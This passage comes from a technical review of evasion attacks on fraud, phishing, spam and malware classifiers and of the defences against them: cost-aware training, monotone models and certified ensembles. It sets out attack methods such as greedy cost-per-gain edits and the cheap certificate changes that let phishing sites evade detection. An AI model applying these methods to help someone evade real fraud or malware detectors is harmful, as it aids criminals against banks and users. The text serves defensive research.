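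Some of the cost-aware models' advantage may come from a better algorithm rather than from the prices. The norm-trained models used an older method, Robust Trees, which checks only a few arrangements of the uncertain examples. When Chen and colleagues trained boosted trees with both algorithms for L-infinity limits on four other datasets, the smallest change that evaded the model was on average about a quarter larger with their algorithm than with Robust Trees.

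Larger boxes did not reliably help either. With four price levels, raising the limits from 12%, 6% and 3% to 32%, 16% and 8% cut the average evasion cost from 0.106 to 0.034 and reduced accuracy. A defender therefore has to tune the box's size even when the relative prices are right.

### When a norm limit covers every affordable change

Norm-bounded training must protect against priced changes if the norm limit includes every change the attacker can afford:

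If every x' with c(x, x') ≤ B also satisfies ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, then a decision at x that withstands every change of length at most ε also withstands every attack within budget B.

This helps explain the Twitter results, where every feature costs at least 1 per unit. An attacker who spends 0.05 cannot move any feature by more than 0.05, so an L-infinity limit of 0.05 covers every attack that costs 0.05 or less. Training does not guarantee that the model resists all of these attacks, but the average evasion cost was above the norm limit for all three norm-trained models.

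When each feature has a fixed price per unit, an attacker with budget B can move the cheapest one by B divided by its price. To cover that change, the defender's limit ε must be at least that large, whether the norm is L1, L2 or L-infinity. The same ε also lets the simulated attacker move the most expensive feature just as far. If that feature costs ten times as much per unit, the defender is training against some changes that cost at least ten times B.

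In the bank example, lowering the card rating costs 10 dollars per unit and lowering either of the other two costs 1 dollar per unit. A fraudster with 2 dollars can therefore lower the email rating by 2, so ε must be at least 2. Suppose the bank keeps the weights 3, 2 and 1 and wants to stop every payment that originally scores 9 or more. The table shows how far it must lower its threshold, ignoring the fact that ratings cannot go below zero.

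| Changes the bank prepares for | Largest drop in score | Threshold must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Any that cost up to 2 dollars | 4 | 5 |
| L1 length up to 2 | 6 | 3 |
| L2 length up to 2 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| L-infinity length up to 2 | 12 | −3 |

Honest payments never score below zero, so the L-infinity detector would block all of them. Training could also change the weights, but an L-infinity limit does not push them towards the card rating, the feature that costs fraudsters the most to change.

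The waste is worse on data that mix numerical and categorical features. Switching to a different device has an L2 length of about 1.41 but may cost only ten cents. If the numerical features run from 0 to 1, a limit large enough to include that switch also lets two of them change by any amount. If a numerical feature has no natural bounds and costs nothing to change, no finite limit covers everything the attacker can do.

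### Evidence on transfer

Training against norm-bounded changes may still help when the bound does not cover the attacker's options, but only a test can show whether it does. Protection does not reliably carry over even from one norm to another. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Kantchelian and others that training trees against a fast L0 attack made them weaker against L1 and L2 attacks. Chen and colleagues' own cost-aware training made evasion harder under both norms.

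Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues ran a broader test in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). They trained models on attacks that real attackers could not or would not use, then measured how well the models resisted realistic ones. If this training worked, it would save a lot of computing time, since the realistic attacks in their study were 3.8 to 22,650 times slower than the unrealistic ones.

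For text, the unrealistic attack swapped letters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack, TextFooler, replaced words with synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". The table shows the percentage of TextFooler's altered texts that each model classified correctly.

| Texts | Ordinary training | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
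| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News stories | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |

Training on misspellings helped, but much less than training on synonyms, and generating four times as many misspellings did not close the gap. Training on TextFooler also protected models against a different synonym attack.

The results were much better for botnet detection, which looks for traffic from networks of hijacked computers. The unrealistic attack was norm-bounded PGD, none of whose altered records obeyed the domain rules. The realistic attack, FENCE, always obeyed them. Ordinary models correctly classified 0%, 71% and 85% of FENCE's records on three botnets. After training with PGD, all three models reached 100%, as did models trained on FENCE. PGD training also did less harm to performance on unaltered traffic.

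The covering argument may explain this, since both attacks had the same L2 limit of 12 and PGD could therefore make any change that FENCE could. However, the perfect scores apply only to FENCE. On other botnet data, Simonetto and colleagues found networks that withstood a gradient attack but failed completely against a long evolutionary search.

For Windows malware, training on unrealistic examples, made by altering feature vectors, gave little or no protection against AIMED, a realistic attack that edits program files while keeping their malicious behaviour. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to the unrealistic changes being much smaller than AIMED's and pushing files in different directions. In the text and botnet tests, the realistic and unrealistic attacks pushed inputs in similar directions.

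The direction and size of the changes do not fully explain the differences in protection. The average cosine similarity between the attacks' changes, which is 1 for identical directions, was about 0.9 for both film reviews and two of the botnets, yet protection was partial for the reviews and complete for the botnets. On those two botnets, FENCE also moved records about four times as far as PGD did. For text, coverage may be a better explanation, because the synonym attack reached a wider range of inputs than the misspellings did.

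None of these realistic attacks assigns costs to changes, so the study tests whether protection transfers to feasible changes, not to changes within a cost budget. More recent work also focuses on feasibility. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition for Android malware detectors with separate tracks for altered feature vectors and altered apps. The vector track allows up to 25, 50 or 100 changed features and counts them equally. Silva and colleagues built a tool that gives less weight to attacks producing invalid or distant records, but it evaluates models rather than training them. Adversarial training remains useful, and *REPLICANT* (2026) calls it one of the few malware defences with consistent evidence of robustness.

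### Trees that plan for a shared budget

A defender who knows the prices can train against them directly. Chen and colleagues' boxes do this only roughly, because they let the attacker use the full allowance on every feature at once. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) instead gives the attacker a list of priced rewriting rules and one budget for all of them.

Tree-building algorithms choose one split at a time, but an attacker sees the finished tree, so a split that looks robust when chosen may become vulnerable later. *TREANT* demonstrates this with seven records whose correct values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The attacker can push only the record with value 0 across the first threshold.

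An ordinary algorithm puts the three lowest values on the left, where it predicts their average of −1, and the rest on the right, where it predicts 2. The total squared error is 2, but rises to 5 when the attacker moves the 0 to the right. *TREANT* chooses the predictions that minimise the error after the attacker's best move, −1.5 on the left and 1.6 on the right, which limit the error to 3.7.

The next split can undo some of this gain. Suppose the algorithm divides the right-hand group so that the 0 shares a leaf with one of the 2s, and predicts their average of 1. The attacker can now cause more error by leaving the 0 on the left, where the prediction is −1.5, and the total error rises to 3.75. *TREANT* prevents this by requiring that later splits give the attacker no reason to change the original move. The new leaf must then predict 1.5 instead of 1, which reduces the worst-case total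 error to 3.

Calzavara and colleagues compared groups of such trees with Robust Trees and with adversarial boosting, which adds altered records to the data as it builds each tree. They trained every method for the budget the attacker would have. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

| Dataset and attacker's budget | Adversarial boosting | Robust Trees | TREANT |
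|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, 30 | 0.902 | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Census incomes, 120 | 0.793 | 0.528 | 0.887 |
| Wine quality, 20 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.821 |
| Wine quality, 120 | 0.732 | 0.544 | 0.801 |
| Card defaults, 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| Card defaults, 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

The methods performed similarly against weak attackers, but *TREANT* did much better against strong ones. It also came close to its best results when trained for a much smaller budget than the attacker had, which is useful when the defender has to guess that budget. Since every method was designed for the priced attacker, the results show that a better algorithm helps but do not test norm-bounded training.

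### Retraining on successful evasions

*TREANT* works only for trees. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, describe a simpler method that works with any classifier and any model of the attacker:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. Compute the attacker's best response for every malicious example.
3. Add any new responses to the training data, labelled as malicious.
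4. Retrain, and repeat until no new responses appear.

Many companies already retrain on attacks they have seen. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, consider this a weak defence because attackers adapt quickly and labelling new examples is expensive. Their method simulates the next attack instead of waiting for it, which took between 5 and 20 rounds in their experiments.

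When the process stops, the training data include every attack that attackers would choose against the final classifier. The classifier's training loss is therefore an upper bound on its loss under attack, and so also on the lowest loss any classifier of that type could achieve under attack. Suppose the final loss is 2 on honest examples, 3 on the original malicious ones and 10 on the stored evasions, including 4 on the current best responses. The training loss is 15, while the loss under attack is 2 + 4 = 6. The lowest achievable loss is then at most 6, so the bound of 15 is valid but loose.

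This guarantee covers only the training examples and requires the simulated attacker to find the true best response. Finding it is often intractable, so Li and colleagues use a search that changes one feature at a time and restarts from several random points. They prove a weaker bound that allows for occasional failures.

On Enron emails with 30 yes-or-no features, retraining did nearly as well as an exact method that cannot handle many more features. With 2,000 features, ordinary logistic regression failed when changes had a low cost, while the retrained version performed about equally well at every cost level. However, the main experiments measured cost by the Euclidean length of the change, so no word was costlier to change than another. Li and Vorobeychik later added a cost function for attackers who substitute one feature for another, such as a word for its synonym.

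### Ranking edits by gain per dollar

Kireev and colleagues give each feature its own price and develop both an attack and a defence. Their attack, Universal Greedy, starts from the source input and considers every permitted change to one feature. It ranks each by

> increase in the score for the attacker's desired decision ÷ cost of the change,

makes the best one, and repeats until the decision flips or the search runs out of affordable changes.

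In the card-fraud experiment, changing the device type costs 10 cents, the email domain 20 cents and the type of payment card 20 dollars. Suppose these changes would raise a payment's score for legitimacy by 0.08, 0.10 and 0.60. The gains per dollar are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.03, so the attack changes the device type first, even though changing the card type would raise the score the most.

A greedy search can miss the cheapest evasion, so Kireev and colleagues compared it with the exact uniform-cost search. Against the neural network TabNet, the evasions found by the greedy search cost 3% more on average. Across TabNet, logistic regression and boosted trees, the median overhead was zero, but the average was 80%, and a few evasions cost more than 100 times the minimum.

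The table shows the attack's success rate, in percent, on inputs that the model had classified correctly, averaged over the three types of model.

| Attacker's budget | Card fraud | Twitter bots |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller fixed budget | 45.3 ($10) | 80.2 ($1,000) |
| Larger fixed budget | 56.6 ($30) | 85.4 ($10,000) |
| Up to the gain from the attack | 56.2 | 21.6 |
| Unlimited | 68.2 | 87.0 |

A 10-dollar budget is too small for a new card, so the first figure for card fraud comes from changes to the device and email domain alone, which cost at most 30 cents together. On Twitter, most bots could evade detection, but few could do so profitably. (Kireev and colleagues valued a bot by its number of followers.)

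The average profit per successful attack on card-fraud detectors ranged from about $10 to $125, and TabNet was the most profitable target. For home loans, the average was between $400,000 and $600,000. The loan figures count the full amount borrowed as gain, which overstates the benefit to anyone who repays.

### Turning prices into a ball

Running this attack throughout training would take too long, because each evasion requires thousands of queries to the model. PGD is much faster, but it needs continuous features and a simple way to bring a change back within the budget. Kireev and colleagues therefore replace the set of changes within the budget with a larger set whose shape suits PGD.

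In the usual one-hot encoding, switching category changes two entries by 1 each, so half the L1 length of the change is 1. Multiplying this by the price of the cheapest switch gives a cost that never exceeds the true one. Numerical features have one price per unit of increase and another per unit of decrease. The total cost across features is an L1 length with each entry weighted by its price, so the changes whose total is within the budget form a weighted L1 ball.

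Some costs need a further conversion. The loan experiment assumes that applicants can pay 10,000 dollars to share the credit record of someone with a perfect score, which halves the distance between their score and 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95. Replacing the score x with the logarithm of 1 − x makes equal payments correspond to equal distances, so the norm ball can also represent the cost of changing this feature.

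The ball contains every affordable change, so the covering argument applies. Because its width along each feature depends on that feature's price, it wastes much less protection on features that are expensive to change than an ordinary norm ball would. But it also contains impossible changes, such as a payment sent half from an Android phone and half from an iPhone. Its definition doesn't keep entries between 0 and 1 either, so with a large budget, the entry for a category that is cheap to change can move far outside that range.

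This looseness may be one reason why training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy on card fraud so much that blanking the three manipulable features would have been better. A real attacker with $30 can change all three, so a robust model can make little use of them anyway. Blanking them protects completely against such changes, so a trained defence is useful only if it is more accurate than the blanked model, which scores 68.5% on card fraud and 55.6% on home loans. On the Twitter data there was almost no accuracy to recover, so Kireev and colleagues did not train a defence.

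### One budget or a separate budget for each input

The simplest version of the defence assumes the same budget for every input. Attackers with fixed budgets made substantial profits against it only when they spent more than the defender had assumed. It was less reliable against attackers who spend in proportion to what they can gain. On home loans, it gave little protection against these attackers, and training for a budget of $4,000 raised their average profit.

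Training with a single budget treats a $50,000 loan and a $1 million loan as equally important. Training against a $4,000 budget penalizes reliance on features that cost less than that to change, and may make the model rely more on credit scores, which cost $10,000 per step to change. But someone applying for a $500,000 loan can afford dozens of steps.

The higher average includes only successful attacks, so attackers may not have made more money in total. Suppose that, before training, 50 attacks gain $100,000 each and another 50 gain $500,000 each, for an average of $300,000. If training blocks 40 of the smaller ones, the average rises to about $433,000, while the total falls from $30 million to $26 million. The bank loses less, but all the $500,000 attacks still succeed.

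The alternative is to set each input's budget to the attacker's gain minus their minimum profit τ, or to zero if the gain is below τ. With τ at $300,000, training covers manipulations costing up to $200,000 for a $500,000 loan and none for a $50,000 loan. This concentrates protection on the most valuable targets. On home loans, training with τ at $1 million reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without lowering accuracy.

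At the same accuracy, training with separate budgets consistently left gain-seeking attackers less profit than training with a single budget. Against attackers with fixed budgets, neither version was better overall, so Kireev and colleagues recommend separate budgets when the attacker's aims are unknown. The method assumes that the attacker cannot change the gain. When the researchers let fraudsters raise the payment amount at a cost of one dollar for each dollar added, training still helped, but models trained to block smaller profits were no longer consistently more robust.

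## Whether a better model can make up for cheap features

Defenders can change how a model uses its features, but usually not how much it costs an attacker to alter them. *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, by Allagan and colleagues, concludes that these costs matter more than the type of model. Its experiments support this for four standard models. Other designs can make some cheap changes useless to an attacker, usually with some loss of accuracy.

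### Four phishing detectors

The study uses a public dataset of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. Each site has 30 features, each rated suspicious, neutral or legitimate. The simulated phisher can only make features look more legitimate, and each change has a cost that reflects how long it takes. Improving a surface feature such as the site's security certificate by one step takes about a day and has a cost of 1. The cost per step is 3 for features such as the length of the domain's registration, and 4 for features such as web traffic, which take weeks or months to build up.

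Allagan and colleagues trained four types of model and sampled 300 phishing sites that all four detected. They then used uniform-cost search to find the lowest-cost evasion for each site.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Median evasion cost | Edits to the three most-edited features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.7 | 2 | 96.1 |
| Random forest | 95.0 | 2 | 84.3 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 95.3 | 2 | 89.2 |
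| XGBoost | 96.5 | 2 | 81.5 |

For the gradient-boosted trees, the three features were the security certificate, where the page's links lead and where its forms send data. Doubling the cost of surface changes doubled that model's median evasion cost to 4. Doubling or halving the cost of infrastructure changes made no difference, because phishers rarely needed them.

The researchers also tried a set of eight features that favoured infrastructure but kept the security certificate. The median cost was still 2, and at least 97% of the lowest-cost evasions began with the certificate. They then barred phishers from making infrastructure features look fully legitimate. With the three tree-based models, this made 17% to 19% of sites impossible to disguise within the largest budget tested, 18. The certificates on these sites already looked legitimate, so phishers had no low-cost improvement left.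 Every site could still evade logistic regression. With only eight features, accuracy was between 86.9% and 90.4%.

### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues explain the identical medians with a proposition about a "cost floor":

If phishers can disguise a share α of detected sites with one change at the lowest price, then at least a share α of the detected sites have a minimal evasion cost no higher than that price.

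The proposition follows from the definition of minimal evasion cost, and it limits the median only if α is at least one half. With all 30 features, about 31% of sites had an evasion at the lowest cost of 1, so the proposition doesn't explain the median of 2. With a set of seven surface features, the share was 62%, so the proposition does apply, and the median was 1.

The share α also depends on the classifier. Suppose a phishing site has a suspicious certificate, which costs 2 to fix, and a suspiciously new domain, which costs 8. With the same features and costs, a model that clears every site with a good certificate costs 2 to evade, while one that checks only the domain's age costs 8. A model that requires both to look legitimate costs 10, even though it uses the cheap feature.

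The last model would also block legitimate sites that are new or have poor certificates, so resisting evasion can cause more false alarms. Kireev and colleagues blanked manipulable features and found that how much accuracy a defender loses depends on the data.

The study trained all four models for accuracy on untampered sites and none to resist evasion, so they unsurprisingly relied on similar features. They were tested on one old dataset, which lacks newer signals such as a page's visual similarity to a real brand's site, so their agreement doesn't establish a limit on every possible model. The eight-feature test already shows a difference between model types.

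### When dropping features helps the attacker

Removing features that are easy for an attacker to change is a form of feature selection, which designers also use to prevent overfitting. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) showed that selecting features to prevent overfitting can make evasion easier. If a spam filter keeps "money" as a feature but drops "cash", a spammer can replace "money" with "cash" without changing the message's meaning.

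Their cost function groups interchangeable features, so replacing "money" with "cash" has zero cost if both are in the same group. Lowd and Meek's cost function would count both the removal of one word and the addition of the other.

Li and Vorobeychik trained four types of classifier on Enron emails, using between 5 and 1,000 words as features, and simulated an attacker against each. They ran similar tests on Ling-Spam and on a dataset of internet advertisements. The classifiers generally reached their lowest error with more features when an attacker was present, whether or not the attacker could substitute one word for another. Substitution raised the error further, especially when each word had many possible replacements.

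They proposed two remedies. The first gives each group a single feature that records whether any of its words appears, so swapping words within the group has no effect. This often beat two earlier methods designed for adversarial settings on the Enron data, but did relatively poorly on Ling-Spam. The second trains a linear classifier against simulated attackers and penalises the L1 norm of its weights, which tends to remove features that contribute little. This method did best in every comparison, and it kept more features when attackers could send more test messages.

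Feature selection can still help if it accounts for attackers. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) chooses features partly by how hard the resulting classifier is to evade. With 100 to 400 features, this method performed about as well as traditional selection when there was no attack, and its performance fell more slowly as attackers made more changes.

### Even or sparse weights

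A designer also has to decide how much weight to give each remaining feature. The best weights for a linear classifier depend on the attacker's costs, as the dual-norm formula shows. If every unit of change costs the same, the designer should keep the largest absolute weight small by spreading the weights evenly. Under an L-infinity limit, the designer should keep the sum of the absolute weights small, which favours setting most weights to zero.

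Suppose a fraudulent payment is rated 1.5 higher for the card, 0.5 higher for the email domain and 0.5 higher for the device than a payment that only just passes. Each detector below scores the fraudulent payment 3 points above its threshold. The last column uses the earlier prices of 10 dollars per unit for the card and 1 dollar per unit for each of the others, and leaves out the floor at zero.

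| Weights (card, email, device) | Smallest L1 change | Smallest L-infinity change | Cheapest evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (1.2, 1.2, 1.2) | 2.5 | 0.83 | $2.50 |
| Sparse (2, 0, 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | $15 |
| Proportional to price (1.875, 0.1875, 0.1875) | 1.6 | 1.33 | $16 |

The even detector is the hardest to evade when all changes have the same price, but by far the cheapest to evade at the dollar prices. Weights proportional to price work best at the dollar prices because each dollar the fraudster spends then lowers the score by the same amount, whichever feature they change.

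Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested the case where every feature is equally hard to change, using spam and PDF malware. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of linear classifier, with penalties on different norms of the weights. The classifier with a penalty on its largest weight performed best against attackers who could make only a limited number of changes. This penalty spreads weight evenly across features, so the classifier must compute every feature, which is slow on phones. A combined penalty on the largest weight and the sum of the weights gave reasonable security with many more weights at zero.

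Sec-SVM, the Android malware detector from *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), spreads its weights evenly so that an attacker has to change more features, but Pierazzi and colleagues' automated attack still evaded it. Requiring more changes helps little if each extra change takes almost no effort. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* also warns that the evenness of a classifier's weights may be a poor measure of its security, possibly because it ignores how the data are distributed.

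### Classifiers that added content cannot fool

Many attackers only add harmless-looking content, which works because the model treats some features as evidence that an input is harmless. Suppose a filter blocks messages that score above 2, and "lottery" adds 3 points while "meeting" subtracts 1. A spammer whose message mentions a lottery can get it through by adding "meeting", which lowers the score from 3 to 2.

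A monotone classifier prevents this by never lowering its suspicion score f when a feature increases:

> if x′ᵢ ≥ xᵢ for every feature i, then f(x′) ≥ f(x).

In a linear model, this only requires that no weight be negative. The word "meeting" would then have a weight of zero, and adding text could not get the spam message past the filter.

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) chose features for a monotonic classifier according to which way attackers could easily change them. A malware author can easily import an extra software library but may struggle to remove one that the malware needs. A digital signature is easy to remove but hard to get from a company like Microsoft, so the researchers recorded the absence of a trusted signature as the suspicious value. They dropped features that attackers could change in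 either direction, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, and merged ones that attackers could swap, such as two ways of importing the same library.

By the same rule, a monotone phishing detector would have to drop the security certificate and other surface features. In the study by Allagan and colleagues, phishers evaded detection by removing suspicious signs, which monotonicity does not prevent.

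### The loss of accuracy

The monotone classifier built by Incer and colleagues detected 61.9% of malware at a false-alarm rate of about 1%, while an ordinary classifier detected 74.6%. The ordinary classifier also used the features that the monotone one dropped, so the monotonicity constraint accounts for only part of the difference.

*Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (Fleshman, Raff and colleagues, 2018) compared ordinary models with versions that had no negative weights. The attackers knew each model completely but could only add content.

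| Task | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Non-negative accuracy (%) | Ordinary evasion rate (%) | Non-negative evasion rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, 2006 | 96.5 | 82.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Spam, 2007 | 99.7 | 93.6 | 100 | 0 |
| Malware, neural network (MalConv) | 94.1 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 0.6 |
| Malware, short byte sequences | 95.5 | 91.1 | 100 | 0 |

Adding seven words was enough to evade the ordinary 2006 filter every time, and adding four was enough for the 2007 one. The non-negative filters were also sparse, because training set the weights of innocent words to zero. Fleshman and colleagues therefore reject the idea that security and sparsity must conflict when attackers can only add content.

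The few successful attacks on the non-negative MalConv exploited padding. The network fills the unused space after a short file with a special value, which it had learned to score as slightly malicious. Appending content replaced some of this padding and so lowered the file's score. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that later studies also evaded this model by appending content. Its own two-part detector became fully robust to added code only when neither part had negative weights.

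A defender can recover much of the lost accuracy by running a monotone model beside an ordinary one. Incer and colleagues flagged a file if either model did, and detected 73% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monotone model alone caught 56%, and attackers could not hide that malware with the changes the model was built to resist. Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus in late 2018 and uses them alongside ordinary ones. The company says the monotone models detect less malware overall, but that one of them blocks malware that nothing else catches on about 200,000 devices a month.

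### Recent certified versions

Some researchers have looked for a weaker guarantee that reduces accuracy less. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) describes full monotonicity as too strong. It instead requires the classifier to still detect a malicious PDF when an attacker inserts content into all but one of the main branches of the file's structure.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove that a detector is robust to a set of edits if those edits can never lower any feature and the classifier is monotone. Conversely, they prove that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotone classifier on suitably transformed features. The proof constructs those features from the robust detector's own scores, so it doesn't give designers a way to find them.

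Their experiments show that much depends on the features. They ran eight automated attacks on Windows malware, each limited to 60 seconds. The table compares boosted trees trained on 40 features, chosen because their values are hard to lower, with boosted trees trained on EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features.

| Features and model | Area under the ROC curve | Malware that resisted every attack (%) |
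|---|---|---|
| Chosen features, ordinary | 0.923 | 99.0 |
| Chosen features, monotone | 0.762 | 100 |
| EMBER, ordinary | 0.975 | 75.0 |
| EMBER, monotone | 0.927 | 73.5 |

Monotonicity gave no protection on EMBER because some of the dataset's features are proportions, which fall when an attacker adds other content. With the chosen features, even the ordinary model resisted nearly every attack, though it had no guarantee against stronger ones.

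In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) reduce the loss of accuracy with an Android detector called MalSets. A neural network converts each of an app's features into 200 numbers. MalSets keeps the largest value at each of the 200 positions across all the app's features, then combines these maxima using non-negative weights. Adding a feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the network that produces the numbers needs no constraint.

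Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021, updated them monthly, and reported results for July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

| Type of detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotone F1 | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23 |
| Boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37 |
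| Earlier neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65 |
| MalSets | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20 |

An attacker who knew the model and could add up to 100 pieces of code evaded the ordinary versions at least 96.5% of the time but never evaded the monotone ones. The same attack always evaded Sec-SVM, despite its even weights. Without an attack, MalSets also outperformed ten of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison.

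Much of its advantage over earlier monotone detectors comes from using every feature. A monotone detector can't flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all of that app's features. This problem affected 32% of malware with the usual 10,000 features, but only 3% with all features. Discarding features had made the defender's task harder, as it did in Li and Vorobeychik's experiments.

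The guarantee covers only additions. Herzog and colleagues leave open whether attackers can remove suspicious features from an app without breaking the malware.

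## What can be guaranteed within a budget

A certificate is a proof that no manipulation within a stated budget changes a model's decision on a particular input. A failed attack proves much less, because a better one might succeed. A monotone classifier's guarantee covers only additions, but a certificate can also cover removals, up to a limit.

Most certificates are sound but not complete. A decision with a certificate is safe within the budget, but a decision without one may be safe too. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly with a certificate. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas testing with attacks gives an upper bound.

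### Splitting the features among several models

In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) assume that an attacker can change at most b features. They split the features at random into 2b + 1 groups of roughly equal size, train one decision tree on each group, and take a majority vote. Each feature belongs to only one group, so changing b features affects at most b trees. At least b + 1 trees, a majority, vote as they would have without the attack.

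With b = 1 there are three trees. In the bank example, one tree could use only the card rating, another only the email rating and the third only the device rating. If all three flag a fraudulent payment, the fraudster can change any one rating by any amount and at least two trees will still vote to block the payment. But suppose the device looks ordinary, so the device tree votes to clear the payment from the start. If the fraudster then uses a stolen card with a good enough rating to change the card tree's vote, the payment clears by two votes to one, because one of the two trees the attack didn't affect was already wrong.

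The split therefore guarantees the right answer only if every untouched tree is right. Since b + 1 is the smallest possible majority of 2b + 1, one mistake among the untouched trees loses the vote if the attacker flips the other b. Mistakes also become more likely as b grows, because each tree uses fewer features. With 33 features, each tree gets 11 when b is 1 but only 3 when b is 5. To improve accuracy, Calzavara and colleagues repeat the random split several times and pool the trees. After r rounds, an attacker can affect at most rb of the r(2b + 1) trees, which is still a minority.

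The actual vote on an input gives a certificate for that input. Each changed feature can move at most one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. The decision therefore withstands changes to this many features:

> (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down.

If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap counts as one vote smaller. A vote of 15 to 6 among 21 models has a gap of 9, so changing any four features cannot change the winner.

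*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) uses this certificate in a method called feature partition aggregation, which works with any type of model. The paper also adds a run-off for problems with more than two classes. Suppose 13 models classify a handwritten digit, and six vote for 3, five for 8 and two for 5. Changing one pixel could put 8 ahead, so the ordinary vote has no certificate. In the run-off, every model votes between the top two answers. If the two models that voted for 5 rank 3 above 8, then 3 wins by eight votes to five, and changing one pixel cannot reverse the result.

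### Voting over random subsets

Randomised ablation, the main alternative, uses a single model. The method makes many copies of an input, keeps a random subset of the features in each copy, blanks the rest, and takes a vote over the model's answers. A changed feature can affect only the copies that keep it.

In a test on weather data, each copy kept 45 of 128 features, so changing one feature affects 35% of the copies. Changing two affects 58%, which could overturn even a unanimous vote. With 21 fixed groups, changing two features affects at most 2 of the 21 votes.

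Hammoudeh and Lowd compared the two methods on two image datasets and two tabular ones. Each cell of the table lists the result for feature partitioning first and randomised ablation second. A prediction counts as correct if it is within 3°C for the weather data or 15% for house prices.

| Dataset | Median certified number of changes | Accuracy (%) | Milliseconds per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
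| CIFAR-10 | 13 / 10 | 62.4 / 64.7 | 7.3 / 5,400 |
| MNIST | 12 / 10 | 87.2 / 93.1 | 2.9 / 680 |
| Weather | 4 / 1 | 76.1 / 75.2 | 0.1 / 310 |
| House prices | 3 / 1 | 65.5 / 67.2 | 0.35 / 380 |

With fewer groups, partitioning could match ablation's median certificate and was more accurate on all four datasets. On house prices, for example, its accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 67.2% for ablation. Partitioning is faster because it runs each of its models once, while ablation evaluates up to 100,000 copies. Because ablation samples its copies, its certificates hold only with high probability. For images, training the separate models for partitioning took up to about ten times as long as training one model for ablation. On the tabular data, partitioning trained faster because it could use boosted trees, which ablation generally cannot. Ablation used linear models on that data, but partitioning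 still did better when Hammoudeh and Lowd restricted it to linear models too.

Partitioning can keep a fraud detector from using combinations of features. A large payment may be suspicious only when it comes from a new device, and if the amount and the device are in different groups, no model receives both. The certificate also counts changed features rather than the attacker's actions, so if the running totals tied to a stolen card are in different groups, buying a new card can affect many models. Putting all the totals in one group would fix this, but then only one model could use them.

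### Verifying tree ensembles

Checking a single decision tree is easy, because a program can work out how much an attacker would have to change the input to reach each leaf. Checking many trees together is much harder because they share features. A change that helps the attacker in one tree may hurt in another, so the program may have to consider combinations of leaves. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8^100 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. In general, the problem is NP-hard when a norm limits the attacker's changes. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports exact verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending largely on the dataset, and finds that the time grows exponentially with model size.

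A faster method accepts some false alarms. For each feature, Calzavara and colleagues count the trees that classify the input correctly and check that feature on the input's path. They assume that changing the feature makes all of those trees wrong. Suppose 17 of 21 trees are right, and four of those check the most widely used feature and two check the next. An attacker who changes any two features leaves at least 11 trees right, which is still a majority.

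In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) train ensembles that are easier to verify. In these "large-spread" ensembles, thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than twice as far apart as the attacker can move that feature. For example, if one tree splits account age at 3 years, another splits it at 6, and the attacker can change it by at most 1 year, the attacker can move any given account across at most one of the two thresholds. Attacks on different trees therefore don't interfere, and their effects on the score add up.

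For an L-infinity limit, the verifier picks the most damaging reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the effects, which takes time proportional to the size of the ensemble. For an L0 limit, a changed feature can move any distance, so no two trees can share a feature. This is the same restriction as in feature partitioning, but the trees' outputs are combined as scores instead of votes.

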